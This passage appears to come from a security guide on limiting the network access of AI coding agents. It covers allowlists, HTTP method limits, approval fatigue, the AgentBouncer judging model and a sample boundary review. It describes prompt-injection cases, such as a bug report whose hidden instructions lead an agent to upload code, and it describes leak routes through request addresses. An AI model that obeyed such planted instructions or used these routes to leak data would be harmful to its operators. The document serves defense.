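An operator can also restrict which request methods an agent can use. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a Codex setting that permits only three methods, which programs normally use to read pages or check what a server supports, and blocks methods for submitting or deleting data. OpenAI gives the example of a bug report whose hidden instructions lead Codex to upload details of a code change. The setting would block that upload even if the destination were on the allowlist.

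This matters because OpenAI's ready-made list for software development includes GitHub, Google and Azure domains. With the method limit on, an agent can download code from these sites but can't upload by the usual methods. It can still send data out in the address of a page it requests.

Limits on volume help against large leaks. Snowflake's system caps each job's bandwidth and number of connections, mainly to share the network fairly. A similar cap would slow the copying of a large database but would barely affect the leak of something as small as a password. Limits on the length and number of addresses are more useful for a fetcher.

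Comparing requests can reveal a pattern that no single request shows, such as a series of similar messages to a new host. The software has to know which requests belong to the same agent, so it needs logs like those in *Beam Model Technical Report*. Lan and colleagues suggest this defence but didn't measure how well it works. An agent that reads documentation also makes many similar requests, so a simple threshold could produce frequent false alarms.

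### Human approval and its limits

Approval works best when a person sees few requests and can understand them, but coding agents often ask too frequently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless.

A test with known dangerous commands is stronger evidence. According to the website Hyrax's account of Anthropic's study, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier caught 89% and didn't become less effective over time.

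These results concern commands in general, not just network requests, and Anthropic has an interest in promoting its automatic mode. Even so, the fall during a session is good evidence of approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention after many similar prompts. The classifier also missed about one dangerous command in nine, so a network boundary is still needed.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which Hyrax takes as a sign that they read plans more carefully than individual prompts. They may also have rejected plans because they disagreed with Claude about how to write the software. Still, it makes sense to ask for approval when an agent needs a new destination rather than every time it uses an old one.

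Claude Code's automatic mode can grant network access for one command at a time. Claude names the hosts the command needs, and a classifier reviews them together with the command. If it approves them, the command can reach those hosts until it finishes. Allowlists tend to grow because people add temporary destinations and forget to remove them, and access that expires avoids this.

*Tracekit Box* limits an agent to 16 pending approval requests and 30 new ones per minute. The limits protect the approval system from overload, but 30 requests per minute leaves a person only two seconds for each decision. An operator who wants meaningful human review needs to allow far fewer requests per minute.

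### The cost of stricter controls

The strongest objection to these defences is that they make agents less useful. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under restrictions common in large companies. The strictest policy combined an egress allowlist with mostly read-only files and no administrator rights. Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, while costs rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy banned.

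The network rules may have caused only a small part of the drop in success rates. The researchers also tested a milder policy that removed administrator rights but left the network open. Under that policy, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 71.9% to 56.6%. Adding the network and file restrictions lowered it only slightly further, to 53.9%. The success rate of xAI's Grok 4.5 fell from 82.0% to 73.0% under the milder policy, then rose to 74.9% with the added restrictions.

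The cost of running Grok on the full set of tasks rose from about $82 to $123 with the additional restrictions. This is good evidence that security policies raise costs, but the experiment is weak evidence that egress limits are the main reason agents fail, because it can't separate the effect of the network restrictions from that of the read-only files.

Controls that judge each action can adapt to more tasks. In *AgentBouncer*, a model decides whether an operation is safe and necessary, unless a fixed rule or an earlier decision already covers it. When Joos and Pradel tested this on 340 attacks against a coding agent, the success rate fell from 99.4% to 10.6%. Most of the remaining successes were partial, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere.

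In runs without an attack, the system blocked at least one operation in 3.4% of the agent's tool calls. Only 0.25% of the calls failed as a result, because programs can often continue after one refused operation. An earlier defence with fixed rules about tool calls wrongly refused about 26% of tool calls. The system added an average of 47 seconds and less than half a cent to each task.

Attacks can also mislead the judging model. More attacks succeeded when the task description presented the harmful action as necessary than when the attack was hidden in a tool or a code repository. A model is useful for deciding unclear cases inside a network boundary, but it shouldn't be able to permit a destination that the boundary forbids.

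Sandboxing also takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuration. Operators can reduce the work by giving similar tasks the same narrow policy and using an audit mode to find what those tasks need.

### A boundary review for a coding agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix bugs in private software. The agent runs tests, reads public documentation, installs packages and saves reports in one cloud storage bucket. Its session contains source code but no passwords.

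The review starts with where the agent's code runs, because that code can bypass any rule inside a tool. The company runs the code in a container with no direct internet access and no route to the metadata endpoint. The agent software runs outside the container and calls the model, the fetcher and a small upload tool from there, so the code inside needs only one network destination, the package service.

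Next, the company lists what each intermediary can contact and gives it separate controls.

| Component | Permitted destinations | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Code container | The package mirror | Refusal of all other connections, enforced outside the container |
| Fetcher | A short list of documentation sites | Read-only methods, checks on redirects and resolved addresses, limits on the length and number of requests |
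| Package mirror | None outside the network | Read-only storage and a separate login for each run |
| Upload tool | The company's storage bucket | A rule on who owns the account, and permission only to add reports |
| DNS and logging services | Only the destinations their work requires | The same review as any other intermediary |

The company's mirror has no outgoing connections, unlike an ordinary package cache, so the company has to choose which package versions to store. *Avalon-M1* points out that a public source of Go packages can supply later versions of the project an agent is working on. If the company tests its agent on old bugs, a later version might contain the fix. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes sending package requests to selected snapshots, which could keep the agent from getting that version.

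The fetcher and upload tool send their traffic through an egress proxy, which has a separate list for each. The proxy decrypts the fetcher's traffic to enforce the limit on HTTP methods. It also checks resolved addresses when it connects. The cloud provider enforces the ownership rule for storage, so the proxy doesn't need to decrypt uploads. The upload tool holds the storage credentials and never gives them to the agent.

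A person approves any new documentation site after checking whether strangers can publish there and whether the site forwards requests. The approval expires after the task. The agent doesn't need approval for each page on a site already on the list.

Before turning on enforcement, the company runs ordinary tasks in audit mode and allows only the destinations those tasks need. Davidovich and colleagues checked before each run that every restriction was active and stopped if one was not. The company should run the same check from the container, the fetcher, the mirror and the upload tool, because a test from the container alone would miss a mistake in an intermediary's rules.

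Several documented kinds of failure remain.

| Failure | Where it could happen | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent includes private data in a permitted request | Fetcher | Few sites, short addresses and no passwords in the session |
| A permitted site relays requests to other places | Fetcher | Review of each site before approval |
| A new feature skips the address check | Fetcher or upload tool | The separate rules at the egress proxy |
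| An intermediary has a software flaw | Mirror, fetcher, upload tool or proxy | Network rules outside the affected program |
| A package contains harmful code | Code container | No credentials and no outside connections |
| The agent puts private data in the wrong report | Storage bucket | Restrictions on who can read the bucket |

The fetcher poses the greatest remaining risk because it can send data outside the company in a session that contains source code. If a leak of that code would be serious, the company should replace live browsing with a stored copy of the documentation. Otherwise, a separate agent without access to the code can do the web research, and the coding agent should receive only the links or notes that a person has checked.
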